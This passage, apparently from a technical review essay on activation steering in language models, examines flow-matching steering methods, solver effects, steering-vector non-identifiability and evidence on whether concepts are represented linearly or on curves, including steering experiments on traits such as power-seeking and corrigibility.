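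The results also do not show that crossing lines are harmless. Wang and colleagues point out that dividing x_t by σ_t turns each of their ideal curves into a straight line. Two of the curves meet at some moment exactly when the corresponding straight lines do, so the pairing matters just as much in either form. The rescaling does change whether the paths are straight. At each moment it is a linear change of coordinates, but the scale factor varies over time, which is enough to straighten a curve. Whether a path is straight can therefore depend on the convention for scaling activations over time, as well as on the coordinates at any one time.

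Other methods reach the endpoint in one or a few steps without straightening the path. *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) distinguishes straightening from these methods, which change the training objective and include consistency models, shortcut models and MeanFlow. According to Wang and colleagues, a consistency model changes what the network predicts at each point but leaves the path unchanged. The network can therefore reach the end of a curved path in one step, so accurate one-step generation isn't evidence of a straight path either.

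## How the objective, the network and the solver shape a path

Training pairs that cross can bend FlowSteer's paths, but FLAS trains without pairs, so its bends need another explanation. Several features of FLAS could explain them: a loss that depends only on the final activation, a small network that runs several times in a row, and an Euler solver used in both training and steering.

### What the FLAS loss constrains

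The language model's next layer receives only h_N, the activation that FLAS reaches after N Euler steps from h, and Jin and colleagues compute the language-model loss from it. Suppose that another network computes

w(h, c) = (h_N − h)/T

and the solver takes a single step of length T. The step lands on h_N, so every later layer computes the same numbers and the model writes the same text. The path is now a straight line. The language model therefore can't require the curve, however sharply the original path bent.

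This argument has a good reply. Jin and colleagues vary the stopping time T between 0.5 and 2 in training, so the points on an exact path from t = 0.5 onwards are themselves endpoints with their own training loss. Training would penalize a detour through that stretch because it would change the endpoints for smaller T. Neither the argument nor the reply appears in their paper, but both follow from its equations.

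The reply doesn't cover the stretch before t = 0.5. Take any flow, with paths z(t), and choose any vector b. Up to t = 0.5, replace each path by

z(t) + b sin²(2πt)

and leave it unchanged afterwards. The detour grows from zero to b at t = 0.25 and returns smoothly to zero at t = 0.5. Writing e(t) for the detour, the velocity field v(z − e(t), t) + e′(t) produces it. Every endpoint for T between 0.5 and 2 stays where it was, so the language-model loss is the same for every b, however large.

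It is harder to say whether the FLAS bend lies in this stretch. A ten-step path to T = 2 uses velocities at t = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on. If only the first two or three steps point in a different direction from the late ones, nearly all of the bend comes before the trained endpoints. Jin and colleagues contrast "early" with "late" steps but don't say at which step the direction changes.

They describe the contrast at T = 2 and T = 3 but not at T = 1, which they also measured. This suggests a later bend, because a ten-step path to T = 1 has five velocities before t = 0.5 and five from then on, so a turn that was complete by t = 0.5 should show up there too. Some of the turn probably happens within the range of trained endpoints. This is weak evidence, because the steps to T = 1 are shorter and Euler paths with different step lengths may differ. The measurements at T = 3 also include velocities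 at t = 2.1, 2.4 and 2.7, whereas training with ten steps never goes past t = 1.8.

After t = 0.5, a path runs through activations that make the target text likely, but even there the language-model loss doesn't determine which ones. The target text for a training example is the same whatever T is, so the loss doesn't reward a stronger concept at larger T. A flow that reached a good activation by t = 0.5 and then stopped would still do well on this loss. If many activations make the target text about equally likely, the path can also move among them.

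### The diversity penalty

FLAS's total loss also includes a diversity penalty, which depends directly on the direction of travel. For each training example, Jin and colleagues average the velocity of the last Euler step over all token positions. They then take the cosine between these averages for every pair of examples in a batch that have different concepts. The penalty is the mean of these cosines multiplied by 0.1. In the ten-step model, the last step begins at t = 0.9T, which is between 0.45 and 1.8, so the penalty never applies to a velocity before t = 0.45.

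This could produce the reported pattern, in which paths for all concepts start together and end apart. Suppose that the best displacement for concept i is s + u_i, where s is common to all concepts and u_i belongs to concept i alone. Let all these vectors have the same length and be at right angles to one another. Two routes lead to the same activation:

| Route | Cosine between two concepts' last velocities | Penalty | Cosine between early and late velocities |
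|---|---|---|---|
| Straight along s + u_i | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Along s, then along u_i | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both routes have the same language-model loss, so the bent one has the lower total loss. Any positive weight, even one as small as 0.1, decides between routes that are otherwise equal. The bent route has a shared start, a sharp turn and separate ends, although every concept in the example is a fixed direction. Random stopping times strengthen the effect, because a path still following s at t = 0.5 would incur the penalty whenever T was small. The best time to cover the shared part is therefore near the start.

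The example works only if a shared displacement helps with every concept, and Jin and colleagues give some reason to expect one. They introduced the penalty to stop the velocity field from collapsing to a single direction early in training, when the language-model loss barely distinguishes between concepts.

Like the detour described above, the network itself could bend all the paths in the same way. It adds a vector e(t), which depends only on time, to the activation before processing it, and the velocity is the network's output minus its input. If "input" means the activation before that addition, e(t) is part of the velocity for every concept and token.

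When Jin and colleagues trained a model without the penalty, the score on unseen concepts fell from 1.015 to 0.932. The score for expressing the concept levelled off near 1.05 at about T = 1.5 and then declined, whereas with the penalty it kept rising and reached 1.33 at T = 4. Fluency at T = 4 was about 0.2 without the penalty and 0.85 with it. So the penalty partly explains why a concept strengthens steadily with T, a pattern that fits the idea of a fixed direction for each concept. They compared scores but not paths, so the comparison doesn't show whether the paths still bend without the penalty.

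### More steps or more computation

The main evidence that FLAS needs its curves comes from varying the number of Euler steps. Jin and colleagues report these scores on Gemma-2-2B for unseen concepts at T = 2:

| Euler steps | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.837 | 0.790–0.884 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.928–1.010 |
| 3 | 1.015 | 0.968–1.060 |
| 4 | 0.981 | 0.936–1.024 |
| 5 | 1.011 | 0.962–1.058 |
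| 10 | 1.020 | 0.974–1.064 |

A one-step path must be straight, and it scores clearly worse than a path with more steps. Adding a second step achieves three quarters of the improvement from one step to three, and steps beyond the third make no significant difference. Jin and colleagues conclude that three steps are "sufficient for the velocity field to capture the required curvature".

But each step also runs the whole network again on the result of the previous step. Three steps amount to a network three times as deep, with the same weights reused at each step. The second pass can build on what the first one computed about the concept and the surrounding tokens. The one-step model therefore has both a straight path and a third of the computation, and either could explain its lower score.

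Jin and colleagues tried deeper networks, with two and three blocks instead of one, but only with three Euler steps. These scored 1.009 and 0.996, no better than the standard model. The experiments lack a control that takes a single step with a three-block network. Sharing weights across the three blocks would also match the standard model's parameter count. If this control scored about 1.015, extra computation would account for the gain. A suitable network certainly exists, because it could carry out FLAS's three steps internally and output only the total displacement. The experiment would show whether ordinary training finds a network that performs as well.

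The one-step model has another handicap. It evaluates its velocity only at t = 0, whatever the stopping time, so its endpoint is

h + T · v(h, 0, c)

and its displacement at T = 2 is exactly four times its displacement at T = 0.5. Training asks one direction and one length to work across that whole range. With more steps, the later velocities come at times that depend on T, so the flow can slow down or turn as it gets further from the start. The comparison also uses T = 2, the top of the range, where a displacement suited to the middle would overshoot. A fair one-step control would therefore take T as an input as well as having a deeper network.

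### Paths that depend on the solver

A neural ODE computes its output by integrating a learned velocity field with a solver. When training also goes through the solver, as in FLAS, the velocity field can adapt to the solver's errors.

Suppose the task is to rotate every point in the plane by a quarter turn about the origin between t = 0 and t = 1. A field can do this exactly in N Euler steps by turning each point 90/N degrees at every step. The field is v(x) = N(Rx − x), where R is the rotation by that angle. The table shows the path of the point (1, 0) under the fields for one, three and ten steps.

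| Euler steps in training | Endpoint with the same steps | Endpoint with very fine steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0.20, 0.31) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0.05, 0.67) |
| 10 | (0, 1) | (0.01, 0.88) |

An Euler step along the tangent of a circle ends slightly outside it, so the fitted field points slightly inwards, which offsets the error. A finer solver doesn't make that error, so the inward correction makes the point spiral towards the centre. The path the solver computed in training and the path the field defines therefore have different shapes and endpoints.

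Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, prove a general version of this. If a true velocity field f generated the data, training with Euler steps of length h approximates the modified field

f + (h/2) f′f + …

where f′ is the matrix of local slopes of f. In the rotation example, f′f points towards the centre. Zhu and colleagues trained models of a pendulum and found that the error in the field grew in proportion to h for Euler's method, and roughly to h² for a more accurate solver. Their theorem gives a solver-trained field something to converge to as the steps get finer, namely f. FLAS has no true flow behind its data, so even very fine steps needn't lead to any particular path.

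In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (2020), later retitled *ResNet After All?*, Ott, Hennig and colleagues trained neural ODEs to classify images and synthetic data. When they trained with large steps and tested with smaller ones, accuracy dropped sharply. The computed paths of a large-step model crossed, which is impossible for the true paths of a field that doesn't change over time. Below a critical step size, which varied between datasets, switching to a more accurate solver made no clear difference.

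One of Ott and colleagues' tasks is closely analogous to FLAS. A particle slides with friction across a landscape with three valleys, and the network has to predict which valley it will stop in. The true velocity field has a sink at each valley, but the trained field had none and instead pushed particles of different classes into different regions. Ott and colleagues call the recovery of the field ill-posed because training on outcomes produced a good classifier with the wrong dynamics.

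Later work on physical systems has found the same dependence. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks with Output Error Noise Models* (2025) reports that an Euler-trained model gave acceptable results only with Euler's method at the time resolution used in training. *Neural non-canonical Hamiltonian dynamics for long-time simulations* (2025) warns that a model trained through a solver is specific to that solver and time step. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (Farenga and Manzoni, 2026) compares training through Euler steps with direct regression on velocities. The Euler-trained models overfitted to the solver and step size, while the velocity-trained models kept their accuracy with other solvers and step sizes.

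Flow matching is also regression on velocities, so FlowSteer's paths should depend less on the solver than those of FLAS. FlowSteer uses a solver only after training, and that solver adjusts its step length to keep the error small. FLAS trains and tests each model with the same number of steps. Its random stopping times vary the step length, from 0.05 to 0.2 in the ten-step model, which may keep the field from adapting too closely to one length. Checking that the bend comes from the field itself and not the step length would require recomputing the ten-step model's paths with much finer steps. The headline scores also come from the three-step model, which was trained separately from the ten-step model that produced the paths.

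### FlowSteer's normalisation and guidance

FlowSteer's paths depend on more than the pairing. Because Li and colleagues normalise the source and target activations separately, an activation can move even when the flow does not change its normalised value. For example, a coordinate might have median 0 and interquartile range 1 in the source, and median 10 and interquartile range 2 in the target. A source value of 0.5 is still 0.5 after normalisation. If the flow does not change it, converting back with the target's median and interquartile range gives 11, a shift of 10.5.

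The normalisation therefore shifts and stretches each coordinate, much as AcT does, and the flow learns only what remains. A steering vector captures mainly the shift, which the learned path leaves out. The path also has no definite location in activation space, because its two ends are on different scales.

To limit the influence of extreme activations, Li and colleagues also replace squared error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that. When the displacements that pass through a point are skewed, this moves the ideal velocity from their mean towards their median, so the flow no longer carries the source exactly onto the target. Li and colleagues expect errors to fall below 1 during training, which would make the two losses equivalent, but training can't remove the disagreement between crossing displacements. If the clouds in the shifted-Gaussian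 example had an interquartile range of 1, about 28% of errors would still exceed 1 under the ideal field for random pairs. The changes were still necessary in practice. Without either one, the 1.5B model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark was below 2%, compared with 78.6% with both.

The remaining addition is guidance, which is meant to push activations through the regions where the learned velocity is very small. Li and colleagues approximate the source and target as Gaussians with means μ₀ and μ₁ and diagonal covariance matrices Σ₀ and Σ₁. They compute

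g(x) = Σ₁⁻¹(μ₁ − x) − Σ₀⁻¹(μ₀ − x)

which is the direction in which the target becomes more likely, relative to the source, at the fastest rate. With ĝ for the unit vector along g, the solver then follows

dx/dt = v + ηg − (v · ĝ)ĝ

where η sets the strength. Li and colleagues describe this as adaptive, with guidance taking over where v is small and the learned flow dominating elsewhere. The equation does something different. Its last term removes the entire component of v along g, so the speed in that direction is always η times the length of g, however large v is. The learned flow controls only the movement at right angles to g.

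If both clouds have unit variance and their means differ by m, then g equals m everywhere. With η = 1, guidance alone moves each activation by m between t = 0 and t = 1, which is ordinary difference-of-means steering. Li and colleagues chose values of η between 0.85 and 1.15.

Guidance also accounts for much of FlowSteer's performance. These are average accuracies over the five benchmarks:

| Model | SEAL (linear shift) | Flow without guidance | Flow with guidance |
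|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.5% | 52.3% | 58.0% |
| 7B | 73.1% | 71.5% | 74.5% |
| 32B | 82.4% | 83.5% | 87.1% |

Without guidance, the learned flow was less accurate than the linear shift on two of the three models. Small benchmarks make these averages noisy. On AIME 2024, for example, guidance raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 13.3% to 33.3%, which is six more problems out of 30. Still, the results provide little evidence that FlowSteer's accuracy comes from the curves that flow matching learned.

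### Steering vectors with the same effect

Different interventions can have the same effect even when they are single vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's outputs cannot determine a unique steering vector. Their proof uses a linear approximation. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits (the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities) with respect to the activation. Adding a steering vector v, scaled by α, to the activation changes the logits by about αJv. If Jv₀ = 0, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v has no effect on the logits under this approximation. The set of all such v₀ is the null space of J.

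The argument is sound if the null space contains anything besides zero. For two vectors to be equivalent on every prompt, v₀ must be in the null space for every prompt. Models have more logits than activation coordinates, so counting dimensions doesn't guarantee that such a nonzero vector exists. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from activations on 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, the activations varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 directions, but 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions in any model. This estimate also measures how activations vary rather than how the outputs respond to them, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown the two to be the same.

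They also tested this model and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits, such as formality and politeness. For each trait they computed a difference of means v and added a random unit vector at right angles to it. They then compared the effects of v and the sum by having classifiers score the resulting texts. They measured the difference in scores as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. With 100 prompts in each group, chance alone would give an average of about 0.11 even if the two vectors had identical effects.

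Venkatesh and Kurapath don't state the length of v. If it were 5, adding a unit vector at right angles would turn v by only 11 degrees and lengthen it by 2%. Such a weak perturbation might make no difference whether or not there is a null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath did use perturbations as long as v in a test on the logits. On Qwen, these changed the logits 85% to 105% as much as steering with v did, and on Llama 54% to 84% as much. A vector in the null space would not change them. The paper focuses on another comparison, in which v is replaced by a random vector of the same length. Adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the logits less than replacing v did, with ratios between 0.47 and 0.73. But replacing v moves the activation about √2 times as far. If the model were equally sensitive to every direction, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, which matches Qwen's average. Llama's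 average is lower, at 0.59, mainly because v affects its logits more than a random vector does.

Weak steering could also explain why they found similar classifier scores for v and the direction of greatest variance in the activations, even though the two vectors pointed in quite different directions. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine between them was −0.54 and d was only 0.19. It would be less surprising if neither vector had much effect than if two partly opposite vectors both made text more positive by the same amount. The reported values of d don't rule this out, because they compare one steered model with another, not with the unsteered model.

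In another test, d between v and its perturbed version reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the variance of the classifiers, but d already divides by the standard deviation, so more variance would normally make d smaller. Their experiments don't establish that the null space is large.

The theoretical argument matters more for FLAS than for a difference of means, which the two sets of activations determine uniquely, regardless of its effect on the text. FLAS has no target activations, and its language-model loss does not change when activations move in directions that the later layers don't use. The cosines between its steps, however, count all directions equally. Suppose an early velocity has one unit along the direction of the late steps and four units in directions that the later layers don't use. Its cosine with the late steps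 is 0.24, in line with the reported bend, but the path is straight in the directions that affect the text.

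## Evidence on whether concepts are represented linearly

A learned path can be straight or curved whatever the shape of the concept, so researchers need other evidence about that shape. They get it by decoding concepts from activations and by changing activations to see how the output responds. The results can look contradictory because people use "linear" for several different claims.

### Four claims about a concept

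| Claim | Example | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is one direction | Male and female words always differ by the same vector | The change needed depends on the context or the starting value |
| It fills a flat subspace of several dimensions | Approval of a restaurant, with food and service varying separately | The activations keep to a line or a curve within the subspace |
| It lies on a curve inside such a subspace | The days of the week form a circle | Intermediate values lie on the straight line between the extremes |
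| No linear probe can read it | A value stored like the last digit of a number | A linear probe predicts the value in new texts |

A linear probe predicts a concept from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. Its success rules out only the last claim. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Along the direction from the center to Monday's point, Monday scores 1, Sunday and Tuesday score 0.62, and the other days score less. A cut-off of 0.8 therefore separates Monday from the other days, and similar probes work for the other six. However, the days do not fall in weekly order along any single direction.

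If a concept has only two values, their averages always lie on a line, so comparing male with female words can't show whether intermediate values would follow a curve. The comparison can still show whether the same displacement works in every context, which the displacement claim also requires.

### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the most careful formulation of the one-direction claim. It analyzes the end of the model, where the model has turned a context x into a vector λ(x) and each word y has a vector γ(y). The model gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

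A concept here is a factor that can change while everything else stays the same. Word pairs such as "king" and "queen" differ in only one such factor. The concept is represented linearly among words if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all similar differences point in the same direction, γ_W. It is represented linearly among contexts if changing only that concept in a context always moves λ(x) in the same direction, λ_W.

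These definitions connect probing with steering. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = kλ(x) · γ_W

where k is a positive number that depends on the word pair. So γ_W works as a linear probe. Adding cλ_W to the context vector changes the log-odds of a word pair by c times the product of λ_W with the difference between the two words. Park and colleagues prove that this product is positive for pairs that differ in the intended concept and zero for pairs that differ in a concept that can vary independently of it. Ideal steering therefore has no side effects on those other concepts.

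The first equality in the formula holds for any two words because the output layer computes probabilities that way. The second equality makes the empirical claim that the same direction works for every pair.

Angles between these directions are harder to interpret. Replace every γ by Aγ and every λ by (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ, where A is any invertible matrix. All the products λ · γ stay the same, and so do all the model's probabilities, but the angles between word vectors change. Training therefore can't favour one set of angles. Park and colleagues choose an inner product by requiring that concepts which can vary independently are at right angles. They also assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, and arrive at

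⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This causal inner product is the ordinary one after rescaling the word vectors to have equal variance in every direction. It also turns a direction found from word pairs into a steering vector, λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. The requirement still leaves as many free numbers as there are dimensions. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so.

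Yao and colleagues distinguish versions of the linear representation hypothesis by which representations each version treats as equivalent. Applying an invertible linear map to the representations keeps parallel word differences parallel, but it can change whether two concepts are at right angles. Parallel differences are therefore firmer evidence than right angles.

Park and colleagues looked for linear directions for concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts that included verb tenses, plurals and pairs of languages. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how far the difference between the two words' vectors extended along it. In 26 of the 27 concepts, these differences aligned with the direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The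 French-to-Spanish direction also separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, although it was estimated only from word pairs. After the words "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector at a strength of 0.2 made "queen" the most likely next word, and at 0.3 "king" was no longer among the five most likely.

The evidence from angles is weaker. Most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that this happens practically everywhere, even where it should not. One reason to expect this is that two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016. The exceptions are more informative, since concepts with related meanings, such as those about verbs, had clearly non-zero inner products.

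The reply makes the same objection to a follow-up on concepts with several values, Park et al.'s *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. That paper represents categories as polytopes (shapes with flat sides and corners), a version of the claim that a concept fills a flat subspace, and estimates representations of more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. But three points not on a line always form a triangle, and four points in a space of thousands of dimensions almost always form a tetrahedron, so finding such shapes is weak evidence by itself.

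All these results concern the context vector and the word vectors used in the final step. Park and colleagues say the results don't address the activations of intermediate layers, which most steering methods change.

### Erasing and swapping directions

Truth is one of the best-studied concepts inside language models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about these models, cites a 2023 study in which one linear probe separated true from false statements across varied topics and datasets. The survey also describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, if a linear property holds in one model, it holds in every model that gives the same output probabilities.

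*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studies a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It goes beyond probing and intervenes by steering, erasing and swapping. Steering Qwen2-7B-Instruct along the direction on 617 held-out questions showed that the direction affects the model's behaviour. In five models, erasing the direction by projecting activations onto the space at right angles to it reduced the score for detecting correctness to between 0.48 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

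Erasure reveals little about the shape of a concept's representation. With two classes, removing the direction that joins their mean activations makes the means equal. A linear probe can then barely separate the classes, whether their activations are round, curved or made of many clusters.

Distributed alignment search learns a small set of directions along which swapping part of the activation between a correct and an incorrect example flips the model's prediction. Five or fewer directions were enough. *The Confidence Manifold* treats only this test as a limit on the number of dimensions, since steering can show that a direction has an effect but not that no others do. The result is evidence against a code spread across hundreds of dimensions, but it doesn't distinguish between a single direction, a flat subspace and a curve, which could all fit within five dimensions.

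### One vector or many

If a concept is one direction, pushing different activations in different directions should gain little. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, tested this for toxicity in October 2026. The study examines a method called CHaRS, which splits the toxic and the non-toxic activations into clusters and uses optimal transport to pair them. Toxic cluster i gets a displacement D_i, towards the average of the non-toxic clusters paired with it. Steering then replaces an activation h with

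h′ = h + α Σᵢ wᵢ(h)Dᵢ

where the weights wᵢ(h) add up to 1 and favour the clusters nearest to h.

Makarov proves that if pᵢ is the share of toxic points in cluster i, then

Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = m_b − m_a

for every possible pairing of the clusters. This is the clustered form of the rule that every coupling has the same average displacement. CHaRS can therefore differ from the difference of means only where an activation's weights differ from the cluster sizes. With the settings in the published code, they hardly do. The average push was within 0.7% to 2.7% of the difference of means in Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. When both methods steered every layer, all eight tests found them equivalent, to within 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising another language model finds the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

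Makarov then built a "selective" map with 32 clusters, fitted to individual tokens, that sends each token mainly to its nearest clusters. A third map uses the same clusters but pushes every token in almost the same way. Makarov used all three maps to steer the models on 3,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text.

A map that moves activations further will usually remove more toxicity but also damage fluency more, so Makarov compared each map with the difference of means in two ways. The first comparison uses the same strength for both methods. The second adjusts the strength of the difference of means until it reaches the same toxicity as the map, then compares their perplexity. The table shows each map's change relative to the difference of means, and negative numbers favour the map.

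| Map | Strength | Gemma: toxicity, equal strength | Gemma: perplexity, matched toxicity | Granite: toxicity, equal strength | Granite: perplexity, matched toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS, published code settings | 2 | +5% | +0.4% | +1% | +0.2% |
| CHaRS, published code settings | 3 | +2% | −1.4% | +1% | −0.3% |
| Selective | 2 | −16% | −3.4% | −29% | −7.2% |
| Selective | 3 | −39% | −7.2% | −61% | −12.5% |
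| Nearly constant | 2 | −22% | −1.8% | −14% | −2.2% |
| Nearly constant | 3 | −30% | −2.0% | −29% | −7.5% |

The selective map does better on this measure, but the difference of means leaves little toxicity to remove. At strength 3, the difference of means cut average toxicity from 0.167 to 0.025 in Gemma and from 0.213 to 0.050 in Granite. It needed a strength of about 3.7 in Gemma and 4.4 in Granite to match the selective map.

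The nearly constant map is almost a single vector, only slightly different from the difference of means, yet it produced much of the same gain. In Gemma, its toxicity at equal strength didn't differ significantly from the selective map's. In Granite, the selective map reduced toxicity further, by an amount equal to 32% of what remains after steering with the difference of means at strength 3. So one direction accounts for most of the effect of steering on toxicity, and choosing that direction better recovers some of what the difference of means misses. Treating tokens differently from one another may also help in Granite, but the two maps differ in more than one setting, and Makarov doesn't claim to have isolated the cause.

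The main toxicity classifier was trained on the same collection of comments that supplied the activations, which is a weakness of the measure. Two other classifiers confirmed the selective map's advantage in Granite. In Gemma, only one did, at strength 3, where it measured a 9% reduction.

### Circles and other curves

The best evidence against representing every concept as a single direction comes from concepts with many ordered values. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week and the months of the year form circles in the activations of some language models. They also asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they changed an activation's position in the plane of the circle, the model's answer tended to change accordingly. This is stronger evidence than the circular shape alone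 because it shows that the position affects the computation.

When the days of the week lie on a circle, no single vector takes every day to the next. On the same circle of radius 1, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is 0.87 units long. Adding it to Thursday gives a point 1.69 units from Friday, almost twice as far as Thursday itself is. The displacement claim therefore fails here, although the days still lie in a plane and a linear probe can identify each one.

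Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models arrange numbers along a helix. The helix combines a straight direction, along which numbers increase, with circles on which positions repeat at fixed intervals. One concept can therefore have both a linear part and a circular part.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line contains. The activations for successive counts follow a curve that winds through a subspace of a few dimensions. The model compares the count with the line width by rotating one such curve relative to another.

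In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell and colleagues offer a theory of why such curves arise. They suggest that the cosine between two activations reflects how closely related the concept values are, and that distances along the curve then match distances between the values.

Suppose, for example, that the activations for different years have length 1, and that the cosine between two years s apart is exp(−s²/200). The distance between activations for nearby years is then close to s/10, so a century covers 10 units along the curve. Activations for years a century apart are almost at right angles, so the direct distance between them is only about 1.41 units, and the curve is about seven times as long as the straight line between its ends. A straight code with the same spacing between neighbouring years would need activations spread over 10 units. The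 curved code keeps every activation at length 1 but uses more dimensions.

This is a reason to expect curves for dates, counts and other quantities with many values that a model must distinguish. It applies less clearly to toxicity or formality, where most steering experiments compare only two extremes.

### A code that linear probes can't read

The days, numbers and counts lie in subspaces that linear methods can find. Csordás and colleagues describe a different kind of code in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a list of tokens. The smallest networks stored tokens from successive positions in shared directions but at different magnitudes.

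Decimal digits work in a similar way. As a number goes from 0 to 99, its last digit runs from 0 to 9 ten times, so no weighted sum or single cut-off recovers that digit from the number's value. To get the 3 in 73, one has to work out the 7 first and subtract 70.

Csordás and colleagues also found that larger recurrent networks used linear representations for the same task. The nonlinear representations they found in smaller networks refute the claim that neural networks always encode features as directions, but are only weak evidence that large language models store everyday concepts nonlinearly.

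### Curveball steering and its distortion ratio

In *Curveball Steering* (March 2026), Raval, Song and colleagues make the strongest general claim that activations are curved. For four concepts, including power-seeking and self-awareness, they divided the length of the shortest path along the activations' surface by the straight-line distance. Many of these ratios were far above 1, so they concluded that the activation spaces aren't flat.

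To get these ratios, Raval and colleagues trained several variational autoencoders on the activations for each concept. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses each activation into a short code, and a decoder, which turns codes back into activations. The decoder's outputs form a surface in activation space. For each of 500 pairs of activations, they searched for the path between the two codes that traces the shortest route on this surface, then divided the length of the route by the straight-line distance between the codes.

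The ratio compares lengths in different units, since the route is measured in activation space and the straight line in the space of codes. If the decoder multiplies every code by 10, its surface is flat but every ratio is 10. If it multiplies one code coordinate by 10 and leaves another unchanged, the surface is still flat but the ratios range from 1 to 10 depending on the pair. Training pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian whatever the scale of the activations, so the ratio depends heavily on that scale. Ratios above 1, and differences in the ratio between concepts, are therefore not evidence of curvature. Dividing the route's length by the straight-line distance between the two decoded activations would remove this problem.

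Even a corrected ratio could exceed 1 on flat data. Where activations are sparse, the decoders have little data to learn from and tend to differ. Raval and colleagues average the decoders' squared stretching, which they note increases distances where the decoders differ. If one decoder stretches a region by 0.5 and another by 1.5, the average stretch is 1, but the combined measure is 1.12. Noise can also increase distances, because their main formula counts changes in the decoder's noise estimate as distance.

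The data in this case likely have sparse regions. The personality trait datasets include only neutral responses scoring 5 to 20 out of 100 for the trait and strong ones scoring 90 to 100, and the datasets for the four concepts likewise contrast opposite answers. These choices are sensible for finding a steering vector, but they leave out the intermediate values that would show whether a concept's representation is curved.

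Neighbourhood size doesn't affect the ratio for the language models, because the method doesn't build routes by hopping between neighbouring points. It would matter a great deal for methods that do. For example, if points lie along a straight line 10 units long in a 2,000-dimensional space, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in every coordinate, the noise alone puts any two points about 6.3 units apart. Ten hops of one unit along the line have a total length of 64, while the direct distance between the ends is 11.8, a ratio of 5.4. If the neighbourhoods are large enough to allow two hops of five units, the ratio drops to 1.4, even though the underlying line is straight in both cases.

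### Curveball on spheres and on language models

Curveball's steering method is separate from the ratio. It computes about 20 new coordinates from polynomials of the activation, usually of degree two or three. It then adds a fixed vector in those coordinates, converts the result back into an activation, and restores what the coordinates left out. Moving in a straight line in the new coordinates generally traces a curve in activation space.

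Raval and colleagues first compared Curveball with linear steering on artificial data with a known shape. They placed two classes on separate patches of a sphere of radius 10/κ, where κ sets the curvature, and embedded the sphere in 512 dimensions. They varied κ from 0.1 to 20 and the steering strength from 0 to 20. Curveball got about as close to the target class as linear steering, or closer, in 72.9% of the settings. The two methods performed similarly for κ below 2, but linear steering deteriorated badly for κ above about 8.

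However, increasing κ also shrinks the sphere. At κ = 20 it is one unit across, so a straight push of 20 units must end far from the data. The same push would also leave a flat patch of that size. Curveball stays near the data because it converts back to activations by taking a weighted average of training points, which can't lie far outside them however strong the push. The test shows that long straight pushes leave a small, tightly curved surface, but it doesn't separate the effect of curvature from the effect of size.

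The results on language models are mixed. The table shows the largest increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer for the behaviours, and the increase in a judge's score out of 100 for the traits.

| Concept | Llama-3.2-1B: Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B: linear | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
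| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Corrigibility | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball wins ten of the 16 comparisons, loses five and ties one. It wins seven of the eight comparisons of multiple-choice behaviour. In Llama it loses only on corrigibility, the behaviour on which it wins by the largest margin in Phi. If curvature explains this difference, corrigibility would have to be much more curved in one model than in the other.

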